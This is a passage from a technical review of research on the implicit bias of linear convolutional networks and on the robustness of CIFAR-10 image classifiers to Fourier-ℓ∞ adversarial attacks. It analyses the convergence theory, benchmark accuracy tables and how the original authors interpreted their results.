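The control experiment used CVXPY, a convex optimisation library, to find the exact optimum by solving the equivalent minimum-norm problem. No comparable solver exists for deep nonlinear networks, so experiments on them can only compare one trained network with another.

### Each optimiser wins in its own norm

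The three optimisers for ordinary linear models are all forms of steepest descent. Each takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its length, with length measured in a different norm for each optimiser. Each optimiser's implicit bias keeps that same norm small, and the experiment reproduced the predicted pairings of optimisers with attack norms.

| Attack norm | Norm that the weights must minimise | Training method | Explicit penalty |
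|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Coordinate descent | ℓ1 |
| Spatial ℓ2 | ℓ2 | Gradient descent | ℓ2 |
| Spatial ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | Sign gradient descent | ℓ∞ |
| Fourier-ℓ∞ | Fourier ℓ1 | Gradient descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network | Fourier ℓ1 |

The 2021 paper's description of these results contains the error mentioned earlier, which attributes the ℓ2 row to coordinate descent as well. The paper's Corollary 1 gives the correct pairing. The four-pixel example rules out the pairing in the description, because coordinate descent did not reach the largest ℓ2 radius there.

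The differences between methods grew with the ratio of dimensions to points. With fewer points to fit, more classifiers separate the data, so the choice among them matters more. In the extreme case of a single Gaussian point in 100 dimensions, the largest possible Fourier-ℓ∞ radius is the magnitude of the point's largest Fourier coefficient, typically about 2.1. Gradient descent applied directly to w produces a multiple of the point itself, with a radius of about 1.1, so the convolutional architecture should nearly double the radius.

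Faghri and colleagues also ran adversarial training against the spatial attacks, and it found the maximally robust classifier when they supplied the maximal budget in advance. Their plot for ℓ∞ attacks shows that it needed this information, so in practice finding the right budget would mean training many models. Adversarial training minimises an average loss. If that loss cannot reach zero, the classifier that minimises it may get one training point wrong and be very confident about the rest. In these experiments, adversarial training could match but not beat the best standard method for each norm, as the theory requires for linear models.

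### Penalising the Fourier ℓ1 norm directly

The last column of the table replaces the implicit bias with an explicit one. For the Fourier case, the training objective becomes

average loss + λ · Σₖ |(Fw)[k]|,

where w is the weight vector of an ordinary linear model and λ is a small positive number. As λ shrinks towards zero, the direction of the minimiser converges to a maximally robust classifier. Faghri and colleagues obtained this by extending a 2004 theorem of Saharon Rosset, Ji Zhu and Trevor Hastie from ℓp norms to norms in general. The reason is fairly simple. A weaker penalty lets the weights grow, and when the weights are large, the example with the smallest margin dominates the exponential loss. Among weight vectors of a given Fourier ℓ1 norm, the lowest loss then goes to the one whose smallest margin is largest.

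The penalty has no derivative where a coefficient is zero, so the experiment used the proximal gradient method. After an ordinary gradient step on the loss, this method reduces the magnitude of every Fourier coefficient by a fixed amount and leaves its phase unchanged. Coefficients smaller than that amount become exactly zero. The part removed is the projection of the weights onto a Fourier-ℓ∞ ball, and the same projection operation keeps the attack within its budget.

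The resulting classifier was about as robust to the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack as the solver's. This is a useful check on the experimental setup, because the training data, the attack and the solver produced consistent results. It also shows that a plain linear model with the right penalty can reach maximal Fourier-ℓ∞ robustness without convolution.

The penalty is related to weight decay, which adds a small multiple of the squared weights to the loss. In a two-layer linear convolutional network, the smallest total of squared layer weights that can produce w is proportional to the Fourier ℓ1 norm of w. Weight decay on both layers therefore has the same minimum as an explicit Fourier ℓ1 penalty. With a small enough coefficient, weight decay favours the same classifier as Corollary 2 without requiring training to continue indefinitely.

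### The gap left by the convolutional network

The two-layer linear convolutional network had no such penalty. Its radius approached the solver's slowly and was still short of it after 10,000 steps. Faghri and colleagues call the gap small but give no figure. Coordinate descent also ended slightly below the optimum for its own norm, which they attribute to the limited number of steps.

Faghri investigated the convolutional case further in the thesis. Thorough tests of the convolution code found no error, and the Fourier transform was scaled correctly. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic made no difference. The gap did depend on the learning rate and the size of the initial weights. Tuning the size of the initial weights removed the gap in low-dimensional problems, such as those with two dimensions, but a good size was harder to find in 100 dimensions.

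The thesis attributes the gap to finite training time in its investigation, but its list of conclusions suggests that the theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues may be missing a condition. The evidence favours the first explanation, since an error in the theorem would not obviously disappear when the starting weights change. But the two-dimensional result is a limited test. A signal of length two has only real Fourier coefficients, so its phases are just signs, and the result barely tests the theorem's assumption that the phases converge.

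Yun and colleagues had already seen a similar effect in two dimensions. They trained fully connected, diagonal and convolutional linear networks on two points, (1, 2) with label +1 and (0, −3) with label −1. A diagonal network multiplies each input coordinate by its own weight in every layer. In theory, the final direction should not depend on the starting weights, but it still did considerably after two million steps, when the loss had fallen to about 10⁻⁵.

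### Why the direction converges slowly

Under the exponential loss, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to exp(−m), where m is its margin y⟨w, x⟩. As the classifier improves, the gradient that drives further improvement fades exponentially. For gradient descent on w with one example, a margin that starts at zero and very small steps, the margin after time t is

m(t) = log(1 + ‖x‖² t), where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of x.

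The part of the initial weights perpendicular to x does not change during training, because the gradient has no component in that direction. Its influence on the direction of w shrinks only because the rest of w grows, at a rate of log t. Halving that influence therefore requires squaring the training time, for instance from 10⁴ to 10⁸.

In the convolutional network, the unwanted frequencies also grow, though more slowly than the favoured ones. The four-pixel example, with x = (1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), can be solved exactly. Suppose that the filter starts with magnitude α at every frequency, the final layer starts at zero, and the steps are very small. The combined coefficient at frequency k then has magnitude

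|(Fw)[k]| = (α²/2) · sinh(2τ|(Fx)[k]|),

where sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2 and τ is the accumulated gradient. The best classifier uses frequency 0 alone. Later in training, each of the other three coefficients is smaller than the one at frequency 0 by a factor of roughly

(α²/4m)^(2/3).

The loss per example is exp(−m), so m is the logarithm of 1/loss. Reducing the loss from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ only doubles m. The table gives exact values for this example, in which the largest possible radius is 1 and gradient descent directly on w gives a radius of 2/3.

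| Starting size α | Loss per example | Other coefficients, relative to frequency 0 | Fourier-ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 7.5% | 0.88 |
| 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.8% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 10⁻²⁹⁹ | 0.5% | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.4% | 0.99 |

With α = 1, training must reduce the loss to about 10⁻²⁹⁹ to come within 1 per cent of the maximum. At a fixed step size, the number of steps grows almost in inverse proportion to the loss, so no real training run would reach that loss. With starting weights ten times smaller, a loss of 10⁻⁵ is enough. This fits Faghri's finding that changing the size of the starting weights could close the gap in two dimensions.

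Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, analysed this trade-off for diagonal networks, which are relevant because a linear convolutional network behaves like one in Fourier coordinates. When a network with D layers starts from large weights of size α, training follows nearly the same path as a linear model with fixed features until log(1/loss) becomes comparable to α^D. During this phase, the bias is towards a small ℓ2 norm. The bias described by the limit theorem, which for two layers is towards a small ℓ1 norm, appears only at much lower losses. Between these extremes, if the set of examples closest to the boundary stays stable, the network passes through a series of solutions that trade off the two norms. In their simulations of very small problems, ordinary starting sizes and losses produced a bias that matched neither extreme, and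 some of the limiting behaviour appeared only at losses well below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

The weaker frequency can fade even more slowly in high-dimensional data. The exponent 2/3 in the four-pixel example is the difference between the coefficients 1 and 1/3. When two frequencies are nearly equal in the data, the exponent is close to zero and the weaker one takes far longer to fade. For a typical single Gaussian point in 100 dimensions, the second-largest Fourier coefficient is almost nine-tenths of the largest. With α = 0.01 and a loss of 10⁻⁵, the trained weight at the second frequency would still be about a quarter of the weight at the first. Such near-ties reduce the radius only slightly, because the second frequency is almost as good as the first. They may help explain why the gap in the experiment was small but persistent.

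### Networks trained for a limited time

Practical image classifiers stop training at losses far above 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Even if the limit theorem held for nonlinear networks, ordinary training would probably stop short of the limit, at a point that depends on the starting weights and the learning rate. Adversarial training or an explicit penalty might get closer to the maximum in the time available, so the maximality prediction could fail in an experiment even if the nonlinearity had no effect.

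The sparsity prediction also holds less well after short training. Proximal steps on the penalty set coefficients exactly to zero, whereas gradient descent on a convolutional network only makes them small relative to the others. With α = 1 and a loss of 10⁻⁵, the four-pixel network still has 18 per cent of its Fourier ℓ1 norm at frequencies that the limiting classifier does not use.

The linear convolutional network came close to the optimum within 10,000 steps, so limited training could plausibly explain a small shortfall in a nonlinear network, but less plausibly a large one. The comparison is rough because practical networks have many filters per layer and different starting weights, and both affect how close training has come to its limit.

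## Accuracy of standard and adversarially trained networks at one fixed budget

The most direct test of the maximality prediction compares standard training with other training methods under the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack. In the February 2021 version of their paper, Faghri and colleagues attacked five CIFAR-10 classifiers, one with standard training and four with adversarial training against spatial attacks. The standard network was by far the least robust.

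### Five networks and three attacks

The standard network is a WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network with 28 layers and about ten times as many filters per layer as the basic design. It also has shortcuts that carry the input of each block of layers past that block. The other four networks come from three papers on adversarial training.

- Yair Carmon and colleagues (2019) trained against ℓ∞ attacks and added a large set of unlabelled images, for which another network supplied the labels.
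- Dongxian Wu and colleagues (2020) perturbed the network's weights as well as its images during training. One of their networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks with additional images, and another trained against ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 alone.
- Maximilian Augustin and colleagues (2020) trained against ℓ2 attacks and included unrelated images, on which the network had to give an unsure answer.

None of these methods uses the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack in training. Faghri and colleagues ran both APGD forms of the attack with default settings and a budget of ε = 8/255, which allows a root-mean-square change of 8 grey levels per pixel.

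*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of image classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, reports results for the same networks under spatial attacks. Its standard test is the full AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes the two forms of APGD. On CIFAR-10, the budget is 8/255 for spatial ℓ∞ attacks and 0.5 for ℓ2 attacks. Each of the four adversarially trained networks appears in the ranking for the norm it was trained against, and the standard network appears in both rankings.

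The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly.

| Network | Architecture | No attack | Fourier-ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | Spatial ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | Spatial ℓ2, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 23.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wu, trained against ℓ∞ | WideResNet-28-10 | 88.25 | 82.33 | 60.04 | – |
| Carmon, trained against ℓ∞ | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69 | 83.86 | 59.53 | – |
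| Wu, trained against ℓ2 | WideResNet-34-10 | 88.51 | 84.17 | – | 73.66 |
| Augustin, trained against ℓ2 | ResNet-50 | 91.08 | 86.84 | – | 72.91 |

The Fourier attack removed three quarters of the standard network's correct answers. The two ℓ∞-trained networks lost between 6 and 7 per cent of their correct answers, and the two ℓ2-trained networks lost just under 5 per cent. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the sampling error of each figure is below half a percentage point.

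Augustin's network had the highest accuracy under the Fourier attack, but it also had the highest accuracy of the four without an attack. Its accuracy fell by 4.2 points, about the same as the 4.3-point drop for Wu's ℓ2-trained network and slightly less than the drops for the ℓ∞-trained networks (5.8 and 5.9 points). Four networks with three architectures and different training data are too few to establish that ℓ2 training is generally the better choice.

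### The ordering expectation

The standard network follows the expected ordering at this budget. It kept 23.40 per cent accuracy under the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack and none under the spatial ℓ∞ attack, even though the two kinds of perturbation have the same maximum length at the same ε. Faghri and colleagues took the remaining accuracy as evidence of "a degree of robustness".

By the duality argument, the Fourier attack on a linear classifier with weights w is weaker than the spatial attack when the ℓ1 norm of Fw is smaller than that of w, which means that the weights are more concentrated in frequency than in space. Weights with no structure, such as independent draws from a normal distribution, would make the Fourier attack about 11 per cent stronger than the spatial one. If the input gradient takes the place of w in a nonlinear network, the accuracies suggest that its energy is at least somewhat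 concentrated in frequency, as the sparsity prediction requires. This evidence is indirect, because the gradient can change considerably over a perturbation of this size.

A rougher version of the same calculation applies to the ℓ2-trained networks. At ε = 8/255, a Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbation of a colour image can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, about three and a half times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Yet these networks were 11 and 14 points more accurate under the Fourier attack than under the ℓ2 attack. An ℓ2 attacker can put the whole perturbation into the frequencies that matter most, while a Fourier-ℓ∞ attacker reaches the full length only by using every frequency equally. Suppose a linear classifier spreads its weight vector w evenly over n of the 3,072 Fourier coefficients of a colour image. The Fourier attack then lowers the output by (8/255)√n times the length of w, and the ℓ2 attack lowers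 it by 0.5 times that length, so the Fourier attack is weaker if n is below about 254, or 8 per cent of the coefficients. By this crude measure, the gradients of the two ℓ2-trained networks appear fairly concentrated, although the theory does not cover how these networks were trained.

The same order appears in every row of the table, so it is not specific to standard training. The ℓ∞-trained networks were 22 and 24 points more accurate under the Fourier attack than under the spatial ℓ∞ attack. Convolution may not be the cause, because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, and a fully connected network trained on them could also have weights concentrated there.

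The size of the standard network's advantage is hard to judge from a single budget. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so the spatial attack may have been much stronger than needed to reach it or only just strong enough. The comparison also slightly favours the Fourier column, because the spatial figures come from all four AutoAttack methods and the Fourier figures from two, but this probably matters little. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues, Carmon's network classified 46 of 50 test images correctly. The APGD attack on cross-entropy loss changed 19 of these answers, and the other form of APGD changed only one more.

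A larger uncertainty is that 23.40 per cent is only an upper bound. A better search could lower it, perhaps to near zero, in which case the result at this budget would no longer support the expected ordering.

### The maximality prediction

The same results are strong evidence against maximality. Wu's ℓ∞-trained network and Carmon's network have the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture as the standard one, but they kept 59 and 60 points more accuracy under the Fourier attack. A different kind of training therefore found far more robust weights for essentially the same network.

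Extra training images cannot be the main reason, because Wu's ℓ2-trained network used none and still kept 84.17 per cent. That network is, however, slightly deeper than the standard one.

Limited training time also does not seem to be a sufficient explanation. It left only a small gap in the control experiment, whereas here most images have a radius below 8/255 for the standard network and apparently above 8/255 for the other four.

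A weakness in the attack could explain the conflict with the prediction only if it affected the networks very unequally. For the prediction to hold, a perfect attack would have to reduce the adversarially trained networks' accuracy from above 82 per cent to below 23.40 per cent. Some defences do defeat gradient-based attacks by making their gradients uninformative, without making the network more robust. But Croce and colleagues accept only defences with generally nonzero gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop at test time, and the APGD attacks work well on Carmon's network when the budget is spatial. A second kind of attack with a Fourier-ℓ∞ budget would still help, especially one that does not use gradients, but Faghri and colleagues did not report one.

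On CIFAR-10, the standard network did worst under all three kinds of attack, and training against a spatial norm also improved Fourier-ℓ∞ robustness. The linear theory instead predicts a trade-off between norms, which appeared in the control experiment, where each training method was best for one attack norm and worse for the others.

Some improvement was expected, because robustness within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness within a Fourier-ℓ∞ radius of at least 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. The ℓ2-trained networks did much better than this minimum, keeping most of their accuracy at 8/255. The most likely explanation is that standard training leaves the network's output very sensitive to many kinds of small change, and that adversarial training against one kind reduces much of this sensitivity.

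### Budgets beyond the guarantee

Faghri and colleagues pointed out that the theory gives no guarantee beyond the maximal budget or on test images. The budget of 8/255 exceeded the maximal budget for all five networks, and every image in the experiment came from the test set.

The point about the budget is correct even for linear networks. Corollary 2 concerns the training example with the smallest radius, while robust accuracy measures how many examples have a radius greater than ε, so a classifier can be best by one measure and poor by the other.

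An example dataset contains ten two-pixel signals with label +1 and their negatives with label −1. Nine of the ten signals have the spectrum (3, 0), and the tenth has (0, 1). The table gives the Fourier-ℓ∞ radii for two sets of weights.

| Spectrum of the weights | Radius of the nine signals | Radius of the tenth signal | Signals still correct at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 of 10 |
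| (0.9, 0.1) | 2.7 | 0.1 | 9 of 10 |

The upper row is the maximally robust linear classifier, which Corollary 2 predicts for a two-layer linear convolutional network. It protects all ten signals up to a budget of 0.75 and none beyond that. The other weights leave the tenth signal almost unprotected but protect the other nine at a budget of 1. Adversarial training at that budget minimises an average loss, which would be lower for these weights than for the maximally robust ones. It would therefore achieve higher robust accuracy than standard training without contradicting the corollary.

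On CIFAR-10, standard training might similarly have given the most difficult images the largest possible radius at the expense of the rest. The standard network would then be more accurate than the others at small budgets, but less accurate before the budget reached 8/255. Testing this requires accuracies at several smaller budgets, which Faghri and colleagues measured for the June 2021 version of their paper.

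A strict reading of the definition gives the standard network another advantage. A maximally robust classifier must label every training point correctly, so a network with even one training error has no positive radius on the whole training set. Any of the four adversarially trained networks that misclassifies an unmodified training image is therefore excluded from the comparison, however robust it is on the rest. But one misclassified image among 50,000 could then decide the comparison, so the prediction would have very little to do with robustness as people normally understand it.

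The point about test images is also correct but less persuasive as an explanation. A network could have large radii on its training images and much smaller ones on new images. This would explain the result only if the standard network were far more robust on its training images than on its test images, even though it classifies 94.78 per cent of the test images correctly. Running the same attack on the training images would show whether this is the case, but the published comparison covers only test images.

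The two limitations mean that the experiment cannot refute Corollary 2, which applies to linear networks on training data, but they do not make the extended prediction more plausible. Extending the corollary to nonlinear networks and test images is an empirical conjecture. The most natural version of this conjecture, that standard training gives the highest accuracy under Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks, is false at this budget.

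Faghri and colleagues similarly concluded that the implicit bias of nonlinear convolutional networks "is not exactly Fourier-ℓ∞", because the adversarially trained networks did better than the standard one. This wording is mild for a gap of about 60 points. The conclusion also goes beyond the measurements, which test robustness and give only indirect evidence of implicit bias.

For a linear network, a bias towards a small Fourier ℓ1 norm guarantees maximal Fourier-ℓ∞ robustness, so a lack of robustness would rule out the bias. An appendix to the 2021 paper extends this connection to nonlinear networks only if the network is close to linear throughout the region that the attack can reach. The robust radius then depends on the output divided by the Fourier ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. If the gradient changes quickly around an image, a network can have a small gradient at the image and still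 be easy to fool nearby. The standard network's poor result could therefore mean that training does not favour small Fourier ℓ1 norms, or that it does but the network is too strongly curved for this to help at a distance of 8/255. Measuring the gradients would distinguish between these explanations, which accuracy under attack cannot do.

### Later runs of the attack

Only the original group appears to have published results for the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack on standardly trained CIFAR-10 networks, and no one seems to have published results on MNIST. Faghri's thesis again tests the attack on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. The 23.40 per cent figure therefore comes from one trained network and one implementation of the attack.

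*Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that later frequency-based attacks typically select which frequencies to exploit with a Fourier or similar transform, but limit the perturbation with a spatial norm. The paper's baseline Fourier attack on CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR with 100 classes) and ImageNet (a larger collection of photographs) has a spatial ℓ∞ budget. It can therefore put a strong wave into a single frequency, which a Fourier-ℓ∞ budget forbids.

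The new attack by Kouni and colleagues transforms the perturbation with a Gabor frame, a set of overlapping short waves that each cover part of the image, and bounds a weighted ℓ2 norm of the resulting coefficients. This bound limits the coefficients jointly, so the attacker can concentrate most of the perturbation in a few of them. Corollary 2 concerns a separate limit on each Fourier coefficient, and the success of either attack is not evidence for or against the corollary.

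Considerably better networks are now available for such a test. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard of the same name, reported evaluations of more than 120 models. In the leaderboard's current tables of downloadable networks, Wu's and Carmon's ℓ∞-trained networks rank 32nd and 35th of 76, and the two ℓ2-trained networks rank 15th and 16th of 21. The best ℓ∞ entry, a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, has 73.71 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.68 per cent accuracy on unmodified images.

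The best ℓ2 entry has a robust accuracy of 84.97 per cent at a budget of 0.5. It classifies 95.54 per cent of unmodified images correctly, slightly more than the standard network in the 2021 comparison. However, it is a much larger network and was trained partly on images from a generative model. The four networks that beat the standard one under the Fourier attack were all less accurate than it on unmodified images, by 4 to 7 points. Repeating the comparison with the newer networks could test standard against adversarial training without that gap in accuracy.

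MNIST would allow a more exact test. A linear classifier can separate some pairs of digits, so a convex solver could find the largest Fourier-ℓ∞ radius that a linear classifier can achieve on those images. Experimenters could then compare a nonlinear convolutional network's radius with that value as well as with the radii of other trained networks.

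## The largest budget that 26 CIFAR-10 entries tolerate

All five networks in the February comparison had already lost accuracy at a budget of 8/255, so the comparison didn't show which of them best withstood smaller attacks. In the June 2021 version of their paper, Faghri and colleagues extended the comparison to 26 entries and replaced the accuracy table with a plot of the largest budget at which each network's accuracy drops by at most one percentage point.

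### A fixed loss of accuracy instead of a fixed budget

Corollary 2 concerns the smallest robust radius in the training set. The June measure, or tolerated budget, is closer to this quantity than accuracy at a fixed budget is. The tolerated budget would equal this radius if the network made no errors on its training images and the measurement used those images, a perfect attack and an acceptable loss of zero.

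The actual measurement differs from the corollary in four ways.

- It uses test images, which the corollary does not cover.
- The attack can miss harmful perturbations, so a network's true tolerated budget may be smaller than the measured one.
- CIFAR-10 has ten classes and the corollary covers two. In his thesis, Faghri expects the theory to extend directly to more classes but does not prove it.
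- A loss of one point allows the attack to change the answers for 100 of the 10,000 test images. The tolerated budget is therefore roughly the first percentile of the radii of correctly classified images, while the corollary concerns the minimum. Images that the network misclassifies without an attack do not count against it at all.

A threshold above zero prevents a single unusual image from deciding a network's result, but the choice of threshold can change the ranking. In the earlier example with ten signals, the maximally robust weights tolerate a budget of 0.75 if no errors are allowed, while the other weights tolerate 0.1. If one error in ten is allowed, the other weights tolerate 2.7 and the maximally robust weights still tolerate 0.75. Similarly, on CIFAR-10, a training method that protected all but the hardest 50 test images could beat one that maximised the smallest radius.

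### The networks and the attack settings

The networks come from the RobustBench collection and include all five from February.

| Type of training | Entries | Images used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | Unmodified images |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 10 | Perturbations that raise the loss within a spatial ℓ∞ budget |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 9 | Perturbations that raise the loss within an ℓ2 budget |
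| Corruptions | 6 | Images altered to prepare the network for noise, blur, fog and similar damage |

One ℓ2-trained network, by Leslie Rice and colleagues, appears twice, so the list probably contains 25 different networks.

Faghri and colleagues say the six corruption-trained networks had no adversarial training, but this is true of only four. Two of these use AugMix, a method by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that blends several randomly altered copies of each image. The third uses a variant of AugMix, and the fourth adds Gaussian noise to half of the training images. The other two networks, by Klim Kireev and colleagues, use relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), which searches for harmful perturbations during training, as ordinary adversarial training does, but limits them by an approximate measure of visual similarity instead of a spatial norm.

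The attack ran at 17 budgets, from 0 to 8/255 in increments of 0.5/255, with 20 steps per run. The paper's appendix multiplies by 255 instead of dividing, obviously by mistake. The main text mentions default settings and a budget of 8/255, which are probably left over from the February experiment.

Because the tested budgets are spaced apart, networks with slightly different tolerances can get the same measured value. A network measured at 2/255 may tolerate anything up to just below 2.5/255 under the same attack. The sampling error is smaller, since the count of 100 changed answers has a standard error of about 10. That would shift a tolerated budget of 2/255 by roughly 0.2/255 if accuracy fell steadily near that point.

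### Corruption training came close to adversarial training

The June plot marks each network's type of training by colour and shape. In the text, Faghri and colleagues compare the types only once, reporting that corruption-trained networks were about as robust as those with ℓ2 or ℓ∞ adversarial training. They do not rank the two kinds of adversarial training or comment on the standard network's position.

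The standard network's position matters most for the maximality prediction. If standard training protects the most difficult images best and loses to other methods only at higher budgets, as the February result allowed, the standard network should have tolerated the largest budget in June. That would have been the paper's most direct evidence that the theory extends to nonlinear networks, and Faghri and colleagues would presumably have pointed it out. They did not, which is weak evidence that the standard network did not tolerate the largest budget.

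The similarity between corruption training and adversarial training may partly reflect the coarse measurement. In February, the four adversarially trained networks lost between 4.2 and 5.9 points at 8/255. If accuracy fell linearly up to that budget, they would lose their first point between 1.4/255 and 1.9/255, and the June procedure would record each as 1/255 or 1.5/255. Accuracy probably falls more slowly at first, which would make the tolerated budgets larger, but the procedure could still miss a difference of a few tenths of 1/255 because it is smaller than one step.

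There are also reasons to expect a real similarity, at least for training with Gaussian noise. Independent pixel noise with standard deviation σ has a root-mean-square Fourier magnitude of σ at every frequency, because F preserves length. A typical Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbation likewise has magnitude ε at almost every frequency. Noise training therefore exposes the network to the same average spectrum as the attack, although the phases are random instead of chosen to cause errors.

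Earlier work had found that Gaussian noise training and adversarial training both make networks more robust to noise and blur but considerably less robust to fog and reduced contrast. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues perturbed images at chosen frequencies and found that both methods make networks rely more on low-frequency information. If the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack does most of its damage at high frequencies, a network that relies less on them should also withstand the attack better. This explanation does not obviously apply to the AugMix networks, since AugMix adds no pixel noise.

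Faghri and colleagues also report that every network had almost zero accuracy at a budget of 20/255. They call perturbations of this size perceptually small, which understates how large they can be. A perturbation that uses the whole budget at every frequency changes pixels by a root mean square of 20 grey levels. On a colour image, its ℓ2 norm is about 4.3, almost nine times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

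This result is difficult to reconcile with the February figures. The four adversarially trained networks still had between 82 and 87 per cent accuracy at 8/255. To reach zero at 20/255, they would have to lose accuracy between 9 and 14 times as fast over the next 12/255 as over the first 8/255. This is possible if most images have radii in a narrow range, or if the networks curve strongly at these distances. But spatial attacks do not usually produce such an abrupt drop on adversarially trained networks, so the two versions of the experiment may have used attacks of different strength. The June sweep used 20 steps instead of AutoAttack's usual 100, which should make the attack weaker, so the number of steps does not explain the drop. If the February attack was the weaker one, its accuracies are too high, perhaps by different amounts for different networks. The code is public, and running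 both experiments again with the same version of the attack would settle the question.

### High-frequency and low-frequency attacks

The Fourier-ℓ∞ attack is easy to restrict to part of the spectrum. Faghri and colleagues replace the single budget ε with a separate limit for each frequency and set the limit to zero at frequencies the attack must not change. They introduced this option to produce perturbations that resemble natural damage such as blur. In their illustrations, high-frequency perturbations concentrate on fine details of the object, while low-frequency ones spread over the whole image.

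High-frequency attacks succeeded at much smaller budgets than low-frequency ones. The main illustration for the standard network uses a budget of 8/255 for the high-frequency attack and 50/255 for the low-frequency attack, because the latter failed at 8/255. Further illustrations use 15/255 for high frequencies and 45/255 for low ones on the standard network, Carmon's ℓ∞-trained network and Augustin's ℓ2-trained network. These budgets were large enough for the displayed images, but they are not measured thresholds, and no accuracy figures accompany them.

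For a linear classifier, the effect of such a restriction follows from the duality argument. If the attack may use only a set B of frequencies, the radius becomes

radius_B = y⟨w, x⟩ / Σ |(Fw)[k]|, with k running over the frequencies in B.

Dividing all frequencies into a low and a high band gives

1/radius = 1/radius_low + 1/radius_high.

With a high-frequency radius of 8/255 and a low-frequency radius of 50/255, the unrestricted attack would need a budget of 6.9/255, only slightly less than the 8/255 needed using high frequencies alone.

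Corollary 2 concerns only the left-hand side of this equation. A two-layer linear convolutional network minimises the sum of |(Fw)[k]| over all frequencies, regardless of which frequencies contribute to it. The four-pixel example x = (1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) led to the flat weights, which use only frequency 0, so no attack restricted to the other three frequencies can change the network's output at any budget. Reversing the signs of the second and fourth pixels gives (1, −1/3, 1/3, −1/3), whose largest coefficient is at frequency 2, the highest that four pixels allow. The network then converges to (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, −1/2), and only an attack that includes frequency 2 can affect it. Both networks are maximally robust with a radius of 1, even though they are vulnerable at different frequencies. Faghri and colleagues acknowledge that the corollary does not distinguish between low and high frequencies.

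In the linear theory, any asymmetry must therefore come from the training data. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a linear convolutional network trained on them might put much of its weight there. Low-frequency attacks would then be relatively effective, but the illustrations show the opposite.

But the illustrations do not establish that the standard network is more sensitive to each high frequency than to each low one. ε limits each frequency separately, so an attack with more frequencies available can do more damage at the same ε. Suppose a linear classifier has weights of equal magnitude at every frequency. To do the same damage as the high-frequency attack, the low-frequency attack needs three times the budget if the low band contains a quarter of the frequencies, and seven times if it contains an eighth. The budgets in the illustrations differ by factors of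 about 6 and 3. The captions do not give the cut-off between the bands, but low bands of this size would be ordinary. Keeping the lower half of the frequencies in both the horizontal and the vertical direction, for example, gives a low band with a quarter of the frequencies.

A fairer comparison would use bands with equal numbers of frequencies and measure the tolerated budget for each. If high-frequency attacks still succeeded more easily, the cause might be the nonlinear layers or the small local filters, which can favour high frequencies even in linear networks.

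Such a comparison could also test how adversarial training affects robustness at different frequencies. According to Faghri and colleagues, Yin and colleagues found that it makes networks more robust to high-frequency perturbations and less robust to low-frequency ones. If so, adversarially trained networks should need a larger budget than the standard network for high-frequency attacks and a smaller one for low-frequency attacks. The published illustrations cannot confirm this because they use the same two budgets for all three networks.

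### How the authors' interpretation changed

In the workshop version of the paper, Faghri and colleagues kept the February table and its negative conclusion. They wrote that the implicit bias of standard training for deep nonlinear networks apparently "does not match the implicit bias of linear models".

The June version's discussion of the CIFAR-10 results has no such statement and emphasises the success of corruption training and the strength of the Fourier attack against current robust networks. The paper's conclusion presents the linear results as a source of "insights, and directions" for making nonlinear networks robust without adversarial training, and its limitations section says that extending the theory to such networks requires further assumptions. Faghri's thesis keeps this interpretation and calls the linear theory a stepping stone towards understanding nonlinear networks.

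The change is partly justified. The theory gives no guarantee at 8/255, so accuracy at that budget was a poor basis for a conclusion about implicit bias. But the June experiment is not evidence for the opposite conclusion, and the large advantage of the adversarially trained networks at 8/255 still counts against the maximality prediction. The success of corruption training does not support the prediction either. It suggests that a network can become robust to the Fourier attack without a search for harmful perturbations during training, but the prediction is that standard training needs no extra measure such as corruption training.

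The June version also compares linear theory with nonlinear networks, using spatial ℓ∞ attacks. In linear models, an explicit penalty on the right norm gives maximal robustness as its coefficient λ shrinks towards zero. Faghri and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a method that penalises differences between the network's outputs for an image and for a perturbed copy. They gave TRADES the best training budget and then reduced its penalty coefficient, which made the network less robust.

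Faghri and colleagues suggest that a smaller coefficient could improve TRADES if the network were large enough and trained for long enough. This is possible, but they did not test it. The comparison with the linear result is also inexact, because that result concerns a penalty on the size of the weights, whereas the TRADES penalty acts on the network's outputs within a fixed budget. With a very small coefficient and a limited number of steps, TRADES is close to standard training, which left the same architecture with zero accuracy under the usual spatial ℓ∞ attack.

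## Fully connected, full-width and local-filter networks compared

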